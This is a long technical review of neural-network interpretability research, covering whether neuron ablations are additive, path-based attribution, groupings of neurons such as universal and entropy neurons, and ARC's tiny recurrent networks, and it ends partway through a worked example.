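Two neurons in the same MLP can't change each other's activations, because both read the residual stream before either writes to it. Removing both changes the MLP's output by exactly the sum of the changes from removing each one alone. Any interaction between them arises later, when a nonlinear part of the network responds to the combined change. If the neurons are in different layers, the later one may also read what the earlier one wrote.

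Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, studied activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with its value on another input. They derived an upper limit on the interaction between the patched component and everything that bypasses it. For a smooth output, this limit is the product of the change in the component, the change in what bypasses it, and the greatest curvature of the output as a function of the stream. Curvature is how quickly the slope changes, so it is zero for a linear function.

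The same algebra works for two neurons in one layer, with the second neuron's write in place of the bypass. If both writes become a tenth as large and the curvature stays the same, each neuron's own effect becomes about a tenth as large, but the upper bound on their interaction becomes a hundredth as large. Pairs of neurons with small effects should therefore be close to additive.

Results for pairs don't show what happens in larger groups. Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that the joint effect of a group equals the sum of the single effects plus one interaction term for every subset of two or more components. Twelve neurons have 66 pairs but 4,083 such subsets. The number of pairs also grows roughly with the square of the group's size, so tiny interactions can add up to a large error if most have the same sign.

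### Pairs in a layer of 20 neurons

An early study of neuron pairs, *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, 2019), used an MLP trained on MNIST's handwritten digits. The network had hidden layers of 20 and 10 neurons and classified 94.6% of the test images correctly. The researchers ablated neurons by setting their input weights to zero, which removed them entirely because the network had no bias terms.

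Removing single neurons from the first layer had very uneven effects. Accuracy fell by 44.5 percentage points without neuron 12 and by 11.6 points without neuron 19, but four of the 20 neurons hardly mattered, including neuron 6 (a drop of 1.4 points). The researchers then removed pairs from the same layer and found that some removals did more damage than the two single removals combined. This excess was largest for neurons 4 and 16. When they removed 12 and 19 together, the network misclassified more than half of the sixes it had still recognised after either single removal.

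Removing two neurons together could also improve accuracy by more than the sum of the improvements from removing each alone. Accuracy on fives rose by 3.14 points without neuron 5, by 0.45 points without neuron 10, and by 5.16 points without both.

Meyes and colleagues attribute the extra damage to redundancy. If one neuron is removed, another still represents the same features, so the failure appears only when both are removed. This is plausible, but the results don't establish it, for a reason discussed below that involves measuring accuracy. The paper also describes only three of the layer's 190 pairs in detail, including the one with the largest excess, so these examples don't show how a typical pair behaves.

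### Testing additivity in language models

*Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026) tests additivity because its method for ranking neurons relies on it. The output F is a refusal gap, the average logit of tokens that begin a refusal (such as "Sorry") minus that of tokens that begin a compliant answer (such as "Sure"). Each neuron's score is the amount its writer adds to this gap per unit of activation, multiplied by the change in its activation when the researchers scramble letters in the prompt's key words. Two runs per prompt are enough to score every neuron, but adding the scores assumes that the neurons don't interact.

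The researchers first removed each of the 105 possible pairs of the 15 highest-ranked neurons in each of four models, one pair at a time. In Qwen3-4B, the interaction averaged 2.2% of the joint effect for pairs with measurable single effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, it averaged 6.4% for neurons in the same layer and 25.9% for neurons in different layers. In the other two models, the single effects were too small to distinguish from noise, so the test was uninformative.

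The paper's appendix describes additivity within a layer as exact. This is true of the layer's write but not of F, because later layers respond nonlinearly to the write. Seven of the Llama-3.1-8B neurons were in the last layer, where only the final normalisation and the unembedding follow, so same-layer pairs had little opportunity to interact. The 6.4% may not hold for pairs in a middle layer.

In a second test, Liu, Li and Wu checked whether interactions explain the additive method's errors. They measured I_ij for 184 pairs among the top 30 neurons of Llama-3.2-3B and 43 pairs among the top 20 of Qwen3-4B, always with one neuron in an earlier layer than the other. For each of 16 prompts, they summed the interactions and compared the total with a "deficit", apparently the amount by which the single-neuron effects fall short of the joint effect. If interactions between pairs caused the shortfall,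 the total and the deficit should rise and fall together across prompts. The correlations were only 0.20 and 0.18, and they concluded that the interactions were noise rather than a consistent correction.

The number of pairs makes this evidence look stronger than it is. With 16 prompts, a measured correlation of 0.20 is compatible with a true value from about −0.3 to 0.6. The additive prediction can also be far from the measured effect for reasons other than pair interactions. When the researchers removed the top 50 neurons of Llama-3.2-3B, a linear version of the gap changed by 11% more than predicted, and when they removed the top 1,000, it changed by 37% more. In Qwen3-4B the errors were 3.7% and 8.6%. The prediction counts only direct effects, so part of the excess could come from later layers reacting to individual neurons. The test supports using the additive ranking to decide which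 neurons to examine first, but gives less reason to trust the predicted size of a joint effect.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested neurons more exhaustively, taking 12 at a time and measuring all 4,096 subsets. The questions needed two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to his enemy, Scar. When Yavuz replaced the 12 activations with their values on a question about the first step alone, the model usually preferred the intermediate answer (Simba) to the final one (Scar).

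Only 4 of 726 pairs in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 726 in Llama-3.2-1B and 11 of 660 in Gemma-3-1B departed clearly from additivity. However, the threshold for a clear departure was at least three times the numerical noise, or at least 0.375 logits in the least noisy model and at least 1.5 in the noisiest. Larger subsets did depart from additivity in a consistent direction. On average, their effect was about 80% of the sum of the single effects. Many small interactions of the same sign could produce this gap without any single pair crossing the threshold.

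### Why both results can hold

The 2019 and 2026 results are compatible, in part because each neuron mattered more in the 2019 network. A neuron there was one of 20 in its layer, and removing it could reduce accuracy by almost half. Qwen3-4B has 350,208 MLP neurons, and removing one usually changes the output very little, so interactions between two of them should be even smaller.

A second difference is the measure. Suppose the correct answer leads the runner-up by 3 logits, and removing either of two neurons lowers the lead by 2. After one removal the lead is 1 and the answer is still correct. After both it is −1 and the answer is wrong. In logits, the losses are 2 for each single removal and 4 for the joint removal, so the interaction term is zero. In correct answers, the losses are 0, 0 and 1, the same as for the redundant pair. Meyes and colleagues counted correct answers, so their results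 could come from neurons that contribute separately to the same lead without duplicating features.

In Yavuz's experiments, the effects on the lead were roughly additive, yet for many questions two subsets with no neuron in common could each switch the preferred answer. Among the questions where the full group of 12 neurons could switch the answer, this happened in 3 of 10 for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. Such pairs were more common when the model's original lead was small, although Yavuz chose the cutoff for this comparison after seeing some of the data.

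The choice of pairs also matters, because the ranking in *Perturbation Probing* favours neurons whose writers point directly at the refusal gap, and direct contributions add up almost by construction. Neurons that act through later layers would rank lower, and Oh and colleagues found that most neurons in their models act that way.

Some neurons in language models are redundant. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes six neurons involved in the pattern of "an" before a vowel. In the layers containing these six, the researchers switched off all other MLP neurons except those that are always active, and tested all 64 subsets of the six. Removing any one of the six left the next-token probabilities close to the original, with an average KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two distributions) of 0.06 to 0.07. The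 paper calls this "redundant voting" because the neurons contribute unequally but can partly replace each other.

A group of components can also be redundant with components outside it, even if the group looks additive when tested on its own. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) gives an example with attention heads in GPT-2 small, where the task is to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Removing the three main heads for this task lowers the correct name's lead over the other by 0.28 out of 2.57, close to the 0.30 that the single removals add up to. The effect is small because backup heads take over, an example of self-repair. Removing the main heads together with their backups has a strongly non-additive effect.

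### Splitting an output into paths

An interaction term shows that two neurons depend on each other, but not through which path. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) divide the output among complete paths through the network. In a network without skip connections, a path consists of one input, one neuron from each hidden layer and the output.

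The method compares the actual input with a baseline, such as a black image, and moves from one to the other in a straight line. Let α run from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and let A_l be the activation of the path's neuron in layer l. A_0 is then an input value, such as one pixel, and A_L is the output. The path's contribution is

C = ∫₀¹ (∂A_L/∂A_{L−1}) ⋯ (∂A_2/∂A_1) (∂A_1/∂A_0) (dA_0/dα) dα

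Each derivative measures how much one neuron on the path changes when the neuron before it changes slightly. Their product is the effect of a small step in α on the output along this path alone, and the integral adds up these effects over all steps.

The contributions add up exactly to the change in output. By the chain rule, summing the product over all paths gives dy/dα, the rate at which the output y changes with α. Integrating that rate from 0 to 1 gives the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. One can also add up the contributions of any group of paths. All paths through a neuron give that neuron's contribution, and all paths through a connection (an "edge") give the edge's. In practice, the integral is approximated by a finite sum, but the error was negligible at the 64 steps used for the main example.

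The paper acknowledges that its formula is equivalent to "influence paths", which earlier researchers used to follow information through language models. Liu and colleagues add a comparison of paths, edges and neurons on one scale, and an exact search for the strongest paths.

### A cancellation that neuron totals miss

Their toy model computes d = a + b − ab, the same function as the redundant pair above. The inputs a and b each feed the output d both directly and through an intermediate neuron c = ab, which enters d with a minus sign, so there are four paths. The direct path from a contributes a. For the path from a through c, the derivative of c with respect to a is the current value of b, which is αb, so the contribution is the integral of −αab, or −ab/2.

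| Path | Contribution | a = 1, b = 1 | a = 1, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a → d | a | 1 | 1 |
| a → c → d | −ab/2 | −0.5 | −1 |
| b → c → d | −ab/2 | −0.5 | −1 |
| b → d | b | 1 | 2 |
| Sum | a + b − ab | 1 | 1 |

When a and b are both 1, each gets a total of 0.5, whereas ablating either one alone gave 0. When b is 2, the total for a is zero, because its direct path adds 1 and its path through c subtracts 1. Setting a to zero would still raise the output from 1 to 2, so a total of zero does not mean that a is unimportant on this input. Liu and colleagues call positive paths excitatory and negative ones inhibitory, and a has one of each.

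Removing paths one at a time wouldn't give a consistent account either. With a = 1 and b = 2, removing either path through c stops the product from forming, so each has an effect of −2. The effects of all four paths, including the direct ones, then sum to −1, while the output is 1. If one path through c is already gone, removing the other has no effect. The contribution of −1 for each path through c is the average of −2 and 0. Here it equals the path's Shapley value, which is its effect averaged over all the combinations of other paths that could be present. The contribution and the Shapley value agree for this kind of function but not for every network.

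### An active neuron with almost no effect

The same kind of cancellation occurs in a trained network. Liu and colleagues trained an MLP with three hidden layers of 128 neurons on MNIST and picked out a neuron in the first hidden layer. On images of the digit 3, this neuron is active but contributes almost nothing to the logit for 3. The neuron affects that logit along 128 × 128 = 16,384 paths through the next two layers, and their positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. The paths are not all weak, because the positive and negative totals are each about as large as in cases where the neuron has a strong net effect, such as on the logits for 8 and 9.

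The researchers chose this neuron partly because its contribution was poorly correlated with its activation, so it isn't typical. They therefore measured cancellation across the whole first layer too, for every combination of digit and logit. They divided the gross contribution (the sum of the parts, ignoring signs) by the size of the net contribution, so parts of +5 and −4 give a ratio of 9. The ratio was about three times as large for paths as for edges, and its distribution was nearly the same in networks from three random seeds. Splitting a total into finer parts cannot lower the gross figure, so only the size of the increase is informative.

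Cancellation was also strong in a model of the mouse retina, a small convolutional network fitted to recordings from 36 cells. The gross contribution of paths between its channels (groups of neurons that apply the same filter) was a median of 6.2 times the net output, and inhibitory paths supplied 45% of the gross contribution.

Patching experiments on the MNIST network support these path scores. Setting all of the chosen neuron's positive paths to their baseline values changed the output by close to the sum of their contributions. The same was true of the negative paths, and both results held across all 100 combinations of digit and logit.

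The paper also presents paths as a sparser description than neurons. Fewer than 0.1% of the paths in a three-layer MLP are enough to account for half of the output change, compared with around 1% of the edges in a layer and close to 10% of its neurons. But the order reverses in absolute numbers. With 784 input pixels and three layers of 128 neurons, each logit has about 1.6 billion paths, so 0.1% is 1.6 million, while 1% of the edges between two hidden layers is about 160 and 10% of a layer's neurons is about 13. A few strong paths may still be worth reading, but there are far too many paths behind half of the output change to read one by one.

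### Searching for the strongest paths

Nobody can list all the paths in a deep network, so Liu and colleagues use a best-first search. It builds paths from the input one neuron at a time and calculates, for each partial path, the largest contribution that any completion could have:

1. Working backwards from the output, the algorithm finds the largest possible product of derivatives from each neuron onwards, separately for each integration step.
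2. It multiplies these by the products along each partial path so far and adds up the sizes over the steps, which gives an upper limit for every completion.
3. It always extends the partial path with the highest limit. When a complete path reaches the top of the list, its actual contribution is at least as large as every remaining limit, so no unexamined path can be stronger.

Suppose one partial path has a limit of 3 and another has a limit of 1. If the first leads to a complete path with a contribution of 2, the search can return that path without examining any completion of the second. Building paths only from the strongest individual neurons or edges is much less efficient. In the three-layer MLP, a search based on edges had to list about 100 times as many paths as requested to find the strongest ones, and a search based on neurons had to list about 100 times as many as the edge-based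 search.

The largest test used an MLP with 12 hidden layers of 128 neurons, which has about 1.5 × 10²⁸ paths. The search found the strongest 100,000 in 11 minutes on a laptop, although it needed up to 80 GB of memory. It is not guaranteed to be this fast in general. When contributions from different integration steps have opposite signs, the limits are loose, and the search spends time on partial paths that do not lead to any of the strongest ones.

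No one has yet shown that this search works on the neurons of a language model. The largest transformer in the paper is an image classifier, for which the researchers analysed attention heads and the residual stream in pairs of layers instead of single neurons. They estimate that storing the derivatives between one pair of layers in GPT-2 small would take 2.5 TB, so a neuron-level search would have to compute them as needed, which would be slower. Skip connections also add many more paths. Even without attention, a path through GPT-2 small can bypass each of the 12 MLPs or pass through any one of its 3,072 neurons, which gives about 7 × 10⁴¹ combinations. It is unknown whether the search's limits would stay tight enough at that size, or whether the strongest paths would predict the effect of ablating their neurons. Gradient-based circuit tracing does run on language models, but it generally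 scores neurons and the connections between them instead of complete paths.

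## Grouping neurons by what they do

A large network has too many pairs and paths to examine them all, so researchers also sort neurons into groups and study the groups. They can group neurons by the inputs they respond to or by their effect on later computation, and these criteria sometimes produce different groups. Clustering algorithms return groups even when the data is random, so a grouping needs a test that it could fail.

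### Neurons that recur across training runs

If a neuron has a specific function, retraining the model from a different random seed may produce a similar neuron. Gurnee and colleagues looked for such neurons in GPT-2 models trained from five random seeds. They ran 100 million tokens through the models and recorded every neuron's activations. For each neuron in one model, they then found the neuron with the most strongly correlated activations in each of the other four.

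With tens of thousands of candidates, some neuron will correlate fairly well by chance. As a baseline, Gurnee and colleagues multiplied each layer's activations by a random matrix, which produces artificial units that mix the layer's neurons in arbitrary proportions. A neuron's excess correlation is its best correlation with a real neuron minus its best correlation with an artificial unit, averaged over the four other models. They called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, but acknowledged that no threshold is principled.

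Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (1.27%) counted as universal, compared with 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. Universal neurons may become rarer as models grow, but testing this would require several training runs of larger models. A neuron with a close match in one model usually had a close match in the others too, most often at a similar depth.

After inspecting many universal neurons by hand, the researchers wrote several hundred automated tests to sort them into families. Each test labels every token yes or no (for example, whether it contains a digit) and measures how much of the variance in a neuron's activation the label explains. Suppose 10% of tokens contain a comma, and a neuron's activation is 3 on half of those, 5 on the other half, and 0 on all other tokens. Its total variance is 1.54. The variance is 1 among tokens with a comma and 0 among the rest,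 so the average variance within the two classes is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, and the label explains 1 − 0.1/1.54, or about 94%, of the total.

The main families were:

- Unigram neurons, the most common kind, respond to one word or piece of a word and are mostly in the first two layers. Some respond to single letters, and 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet had a universal neuron.
- Previous-token neurons respond to the token before the current one, and are most common in layers 4 to 6.
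- Position neurons respond to how far into the text a token is.
- Syntax neurons respond to features such as negation, plurals and verb forms.
- Semantic neurons respond to topics or contexts, such as places in Japan or medical text.

If a family's label explains little of a neuron's variance, the neuron doesn't belong in that family. This test works well for digits and commas but less well for topics, for which the researchers had only rough labels. Many interpretable neurons therefore probably remain unsorted.

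Gurnee and colleagues also grouped neurons by the direct effect of their output weights on the logits. Prediction neurons raise the logits of a small set of related tokens, such as years, and suppression neurons lower the logits of such a set. Partition neurons raise the logits of one large part of the vocabulary and lower those of the rest. In all five GPT-2 medium models, prediction neurons became more common after the halfway point, but suppression neurons outnumbered them in the final layers. Five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern.

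Suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token is one of those they suppress. For example, a neuron that lowers the logits of years tends to fire just before a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain, and that many prediction and suppression neurons together produce a better-calibrated estimate than any one of them alone.

### Near-duplicate neurons

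Many universal neurons seemed to have duplicates in the same model. The researchers counted 105 neurons that respond to the marker at the beginning of a text. This is odd because one neuron with output weights twice as long could replace two identical ones. Gurnee and colleagues offer five possible explanations:

1. Weight decay, a training penalty on the squared length of weight vectors, may favour spreading the work. One writer of length 2 costs 4, while two of length 1 cost 2, although the second neuron also needs its own input weights.
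2. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, may reward spare copies. In these models, however, it acted on the MLP's output and not on single neurons.
3. Some duplicates may be leftovers that were useful earlier in training.
4. The neurons may agree only on a common feature and respond to different rare ones.
5. Each neuron may detect the same feature with its own errors, which partly cancel when the outputs add up.

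To narrow down the explanations, the researchers compared the neurons' weights and found very few literal duplicates. They took this as evidence for the fourth and fifth explanations, though it doesn't distinguish between them. If the fourth is right, neurons in a group of apparent duplicates would behave differently on text that contains the rare features. If the fifth is right, removing one neuron from the group should do little harm, as with the redundant neurons in joint ablations.

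### Whether universal neurons matter more

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed universal neurons through training in five GPT-2 small models, using 5 million tokens. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% at 100,000 steps to 5.71% at 300,000. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one (above 90% in the last two layers), so most of these neurons become universal early in training and remain so.

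The researchers also set universal neurons to zero, which changed the model's predictions much more than zeroing non-universal neurons did. The effect was by far the largest in the first layer. The comparison is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't state how many neurons the control removed. It describes the control as ablating all non-universal neurons, which would be about 94% of the total, and reports minimal change. It would be very surprising if a language model worked almost normally without that many of its MLP neurons. A convincing test would remove equal numbers of universal and non-universal neurons from the same layer, matched for activity and the length of their weight vectors. Gurnee and colleagues had already found that universal neurons tend to have unusually long weight vectors, so zeroing them might have a larger effect for that reason alone.

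### Neurons that regulate confidence

Some neurons can be grouped because they affect the output in the same unusual way. In the last layer of GPT-2 medium, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron with a very large weight norm whose direct effect on the logits varied less across tokens than that of any other neuron. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so this neuron appeared to do almost nothing. But when the researchers artificially increased its activation, the model's predictions became more spread out, which means their entropy rose, so they called it an entropy neuron. A second neuron, whose output weights point in almost the opposite direction, lowered the entropy.

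*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how entropy neurons work. The study selected six neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 small that had long output weight vectors and little variation in their effects on the logits. The unembedding matrix has 768 perpendicular input directions, about a dozen of which barely affect the logits. The six neurons write almost entirely along that dozen. Their output therefore has almost no direct effect on the logits, but it lengthens the residual stream vector, so the final normalisation shrinks the vector's other components.

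Suppose the stream has length 5, all along directions that the unembedding reads, and the top token leads the only other candidate by 4 logits, which gives it a probability of 98%. An entropy neuron now adds 12 units along a direction that the unembedding ignores, so the stream's length becomes √(5² + 12²) = 13. Leaving aside the subtraction of the mean, normalisation shrinks the part that the unembedding reads to 5/13 of its earlier size. The top token's lead falls to 1.54 logits and its probability to 82%, but it still ranks first.

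To test this mechanism, the researchers mean-ablated each neuron and measured the change in loss twice, first letting the normalisation respond to the ablation and then keeping its scaling factor fixed. The two results differed substantially for the entropy neurons but not significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For some entropy neurons, only a small fraction of the effect remained when the scaling was fixed. This is a strong test because the researchers selected the entropy neurons by their weights, so the intervention could rule out any neuron that had the same effect both times. Stolfo and colleagues also found entropy neurons in Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2B, Phi-2 and other models.

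Their second group, token-frequency neurons, adjusts confidence differently. When a model is uncertain, its predictions tend to move closer to the overall frequencies of tokens in its training text. The researchers represented these frequencies as a direction in logit space whose entry for each token is its log frequency minus the average. They then ablated neurons while keeping the logits' component along this direction fixed. If ablating a neuron had much less effect with this component fixed, the neuron must have been acting through token frequency.

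The clearest example, in Pythia-410M, moves predictions towards the training frequencies, but its output weights suppress common tokens and promote rare ones. This makes sense if the model predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants. Sorting neurons only by the tokens they promote could easily lead to the wrong conclusion about this neuron's effect. Measuring how far each neuron moves predictions relative to token frequencies isn't enough either, because some entropy neurons move them about as far, but in a different way.

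Entropy neurons appear to work as a hedge. One in GPT-2 small slightly raises the loss when the model is right but prevents large losses when it is confidently wrong. Stolfo and colleagues tested this neuron on sequences of 100 tokens repeated once, where the second half is easy to predict. When they capped its activation at its first-half average, the output entropy fell by up to 70%. The neuron's activation also fell when they disabled an induction head, an attention head that detects and continues repeated text, so the neuron depends on a signal that the text is repeating.

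### Clustering neurons in image classifiers

The methods described so far rely on people to recognise a family or a mechanism. Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *NeurFlow*, automated the grouping for image classifiers, where a neuron usually means a channel. Their method starts from the output neuron for one class, such as "bee", and works backwards:

1. They cut the images that the network assigns to the class into about 2,500 patches of three sizes. For each neuron under study, they take the 50 patches that activate it most, which they call its concept.
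2. They look for up to 16 core neurons in the previous layer whose removal would replace as many of those 50 patches as possible. Trying every set is infeasible, so they score neurons one at a time with integrated gradients, which multiplies a neuron's activation by the average slope of the target's response as that activation rises from zero. They keep the 16 neurons with the largest absolute scores.
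3. They divide each core neuron's 50 patches into clusters. Two patches are similar if they produce similar average activations in the channels of the layer before. The number of clusters is the one with the best silhouette score, which compares distances within clusters with distances between them.
4. They pool the patch clusters of all the core neurons in the layer and cluster these again. Neurons whose patch clusters end up together form a group. A neuron that responds to both petals and leaves can therefore belong to two groups.
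5. They repeat this layer by layer. The link between two groups is the sum of the scores between their neurons, so the result is a tree of groups that leads to the class.

Most of the paper's measurements test the choice of core neurons in ResNet50 and GoogLeNet. Across 15,000 comparisons per layer and model, random sets of neurons rarely changed the target's top patches more than the core neurons did, and when they did, the difference was small. Masking the core neurons in one late layer of GoogLeNet reduced accuracy to nearly zero, while masking random neurons had little effect. Keeping only the core neurons preserved accuracy much better than keeping the same number of random ones. The scores for single neurons correlated above 0.6 with how much the target's patches changed when the neuron was removed, but the correlation was weaker for larger sets.

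These results support step 2 but not the grouping in steps 3 and 4, because the same neurons would pass however they were grouped. The best evidence for the groups comes from images that ResNet50 wrongly classified as bees. Cao and colleagues found one group for pink petals and another for green backgrounds. Masking either group changed the prediction, while masking random neurons barely affected it. The images whose "bee" logit fell most also contained the matching feature, which is better evidence that the groups match their labels. A stricter control would mask the same number of core neurons drawn from different groups, because any set of core neurons should matter more than a random set.

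### Following one concept forward through the layers

A tree built backwards from a class can only contain concepts that matter for that class. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, instead start from a single image and work forwards. Each neuron whose activation on the image ranks in the top 1% across all images becomes the root of its own circuit. The researchers link it to a neuron in the next layer if the pair passes two tests:

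- *Sensitivity:* setting the first neuron to zero must lower the second neuron's activation by an unusually large amount compared with other neurons in that layer.
- *Semantic flow:* the images that activate the first neuron most must overlap more than average with those that activate the second. If 4 of the first neuron's top 10 images are also among the second's, the score is 0.4.

The search then repeats from each newly linked neuron until no further link passes the tests. The second test removes neurons that strongly affect each other but respond to unrelated images. One photograph of a scoreboard produced 17 circuits, including ones for the sky, flags and a clock. Because the search doesn't start from a class, it can also find features that several classes share, such as wheels in images of tanks and minibuses.

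Removing the neurons in an image's circuits from ResNet50 lowered the average logit from 17.17 to 6.41. Removing the same number of random neurons lowered it only to 15.66, and removing neurons outside the circuits lowered it to 16.12. The gap was much smaller in MobileNetV3, where removing the circuits lowered the logit from 17.34 to 12.95 and removing random neurons lowered it to 15.01. The comparison also somewhat favors the circuits, because each circuit starts from a neuron that is unusually active on the image, and zeroing an active neuron changes more than zeroing a less active one. Kwon and colleagues say the result shows that the circuits are faithful, but testing faithfulness usually requires keeping only the circuit and checking that the network still works. Cao and colleagues' test, which keeps only the core neurons, is closer to that.

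The search can also miss neurons that belong in a circuit. It counts only links in which the first neuron supports the second, so it leaves out inhibition. And because it silences one neuron at a time, it can miss redundant ones. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that measuring every combination would be more complete but would take too long.

### Features stored as overlapping sets of neurons

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) found groups of neurons from the weights alone, in small networks that compute logical formulas. They propose that networks use feature channel coding, in which each feature is computed on a set of neurons, called the feature's code, and one neuron can belong to several codes.

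In the simplest version, a network computes "x3 and x6", where each input is 1 if true and 0 if false. Neurons 4 and 10 both give x3 and x6 a weight of 1 and have a bias of −1, so each computes ReLU(x3 + x6 − 1). This is 1 if both inputs are true and 0 otherwise.

The researchers tested whether training produces such codes by training a network with 16 inputs and 16 hidden neurons on a formula that is true when both inputs in at least one of eight specified pairs are true. In one trained network, the code for the pair x3 and x11 was neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15, all of which had positive weights for both inputs. The code for x5 and x12 was neurons 6, 8, 9, 10 and 15. Neuron 4 belonged to the codes of four pairs, so its activation alone was not enough to identify which pair was true.

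The table shows which neurons in these codes respond, if every positive weight is 1 and every bias is −1.

| True inputs | A pair in the formula? | Responding neurons |
|---|---|---|
| x3 and x11 | yes | 0, 4, 6, 10, 12, 15 |
| x3 and x4 | no | 0, 4 |
| x3 and x5 | no | 6, 10, 15 |

A correct pair activates its whole code, while a wrong combination activates only the neurons that two codes share. The output neuron can distinguish the two cases by the size of the total. Other neurons, which have negative output weights, help reject wrong combinations. For example, neuron 3 responds when x3 and x4 are both true and pushes the answer towards false. It responds much less when x3 and x11 are both true, because its weights for those two inputs have opposite signs.

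The researchers know the formula here, so they can easily recognise a mistaken group. They tried to recover the formula's pairs of inputs from the first layer's weights. They took the weights' absolute values, which removes the opposite signs in neurons like neuron 3, and matched each input with the one whose weights correlated most closely with its own. When the network had enough training data to learn the formula well, this method almost always recovered every pair.

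Codes also help explain when a network fails. In another experiment, each clause joined four inputs, and a neuron counted towards a clause's code if it had positive weights for all four and a positive output weight. About half the neurons have positive output weights, and about half of their input weights are positive, so a network with n neurons and v inputs has roughly nv/4 weights that codes can use. Each neuron in a code uses four of them, so k clauses can have about nv/(16k) coding neurons each. With 32 neurons, 32 inputs and 32 clauses, that is 2. Training error began to accumulate at about the point where the measured average number of coding neurons per clause fell below a threshold between 1.5 and 2. The match doesn't prove that a shortage of codes causes the errors, but the prediction is more specific than those of most accounts of grouping.

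The network in the table has 16 neurons for eight pairs, so each pair could have had its own neuron. Neurons can therefore be polysemantic even when there are fewer features than neurons. Adler and colleagues suggest that training usually finds overlapping codes because they far outnumber non-overlapping ones, but they haven't proved this.

This method is much harder to apply to a language model. In these small networks, each column of the first weight matrix belongs to a known logical variable. The residual stream has no such labelled columns, so one would first have to find the features that the neurons take as input. Adler and colleagues propose a way to separate the layers of deeper networks, but their tests are preliminary.

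### What groups add, and how much depends on the method

Groups are most useful when a single neuron is ambiguous and a whole layer is too coarse. In the network trained on logical formulas, neuron 4 responds to four pairs, and removing the whole hidden layer would destroy the answer for all eight pairs. The code shows how the network detects one pair. In ResNet50, petals and green backgrounds contribute to the same wrong answer in the same layer, so removing the layer couldn't separate their effects. A single entropy neuron is enough to show the effect, but grouping entropy neurons is still useful because a mechanism found in one predicts what others with similar output weights will do, even in other models.

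The size of a group can depend heavily on its threshold. At the end of the period that Nandan and colleagues studied, 11.33% of neurons were universal at a threshold of 0.4, 5.71% at 0.5 and 2.41% at 0.6. Nandan and colleagues also compare two models at a time, while Gurnee and colleagues average over four, so the 5.71% isn't directly comparable to the earlier 4.16% for GPT-2 small. It is safer to say that a small minority of neurons have close counterparts than to give a single percentage.

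The choice of data also matters, because NeurFlow takes its patches from images of one class. The same neuron can therefore have one concept in the tree for "bee" and another in the tree for "great white shark". NeurFlow also uses only the 50 patches that activate a neuron most strongly, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that this ignores weaker activations, which may have a different meaning. Within those limits, the choice of core neurons is fairly stable. When NeurFlow used between 30 and 190 patches instead of 50, an average of at least 14 of the 16 core neurons stayed the same.

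The number of groups has had less scrutiny. Choosing the clustering with the highest silhouette score gives the best-separated groups among those tried, but they may still be poorly separated. *NeurFlow* varies the number of patches, the number of core neurons and the scoring method in its robustness checks, but doesn't repeat the clustering with a different distance or number of clusters. Until someone does that, the evidence for where it draws the boundaries between groups is weaker than the evidence that the neurons in them matter to the network.

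## Writing a predictive model of individual neurons

A label such as "previous-token neuron" or "petals" describes roughly when a neuron responds, but not how strongly it will respond to a new input or what the network will output as a result. A neuron-level model has to predict at least the activation. To predict the network's behaviour too, it needs a rule for every neuron that matters and an account of how their outputs combine.

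This is hard even for very small networks. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC believes it more or less fully understands one with 32 parameters, but it still doesn't understand another with 432, despite substantial effort.

Both of those networks receive a list of numbers and have to give the position of the second-largest. They are recurrent, which means that they read one number at a time and update the same set of neurons after each:

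h_{t+1} = ReLU(W h_t + w x_t)

Here h_t is the list of activations after t numbers, and x_t is the next number, counting from x_0. All activations start at zero. The weights w apply to the new number, and the weights W apply to the neurons' previous activations. There are no bias terms. After the last number, a third set of weights turns the activations into one logit per position, and the position with the highest logit is the answer.

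### Two neurons that compare two numbers

In a list of two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC's network for this task has two neurons and 10 weights, and it makes about one error in 13,000.

ARC first rescaled the neurons, without changing the outputs, so that neuron 1 has a weight of +1 on each new number and neuron 2 has a weight of −1. ARC also built an ideal version by hand, in which each neuron has a weight of −1 on its own previous activation and +1 on the other's. After both numbers, neuron 1 in this version has activation ReLU(x_1 − x_0) and neuron 2 has ReLU(x_0 − x_1). If the numbers are 3 and 5, the activations are (3, 0) after the first number and (2, 0) after the second. Neuron 1 raises the logit for the first position and lowers the logit for the second, so the network correctly picks the 3.

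The trained network's recurrent weights have the same signs, but each neuron's weight on itself can be weaker than −1 and its weight on the other can be stronger than +1. Suppose these weights are −0.8 and 1.2 and the first number is 10. Neuron 1 then has the activation x_1 − 8 when the second number, x_1, is above 8, and neuron 2 has the activation 12 − x_1 when x_1 is below 12. Describing neuron 1 as detecting that the second number is larger would therefore be wrong for every value between 8 and 10. But if the output weights are equally strong, the network's choice depends on the difference between the two activations. When both neurons are active, that difference is (12 − x_1) − (x_1 − 8) = 20 − 2x_1, which changes sign at exactly 10 because the errors in the two thresholds cancel.

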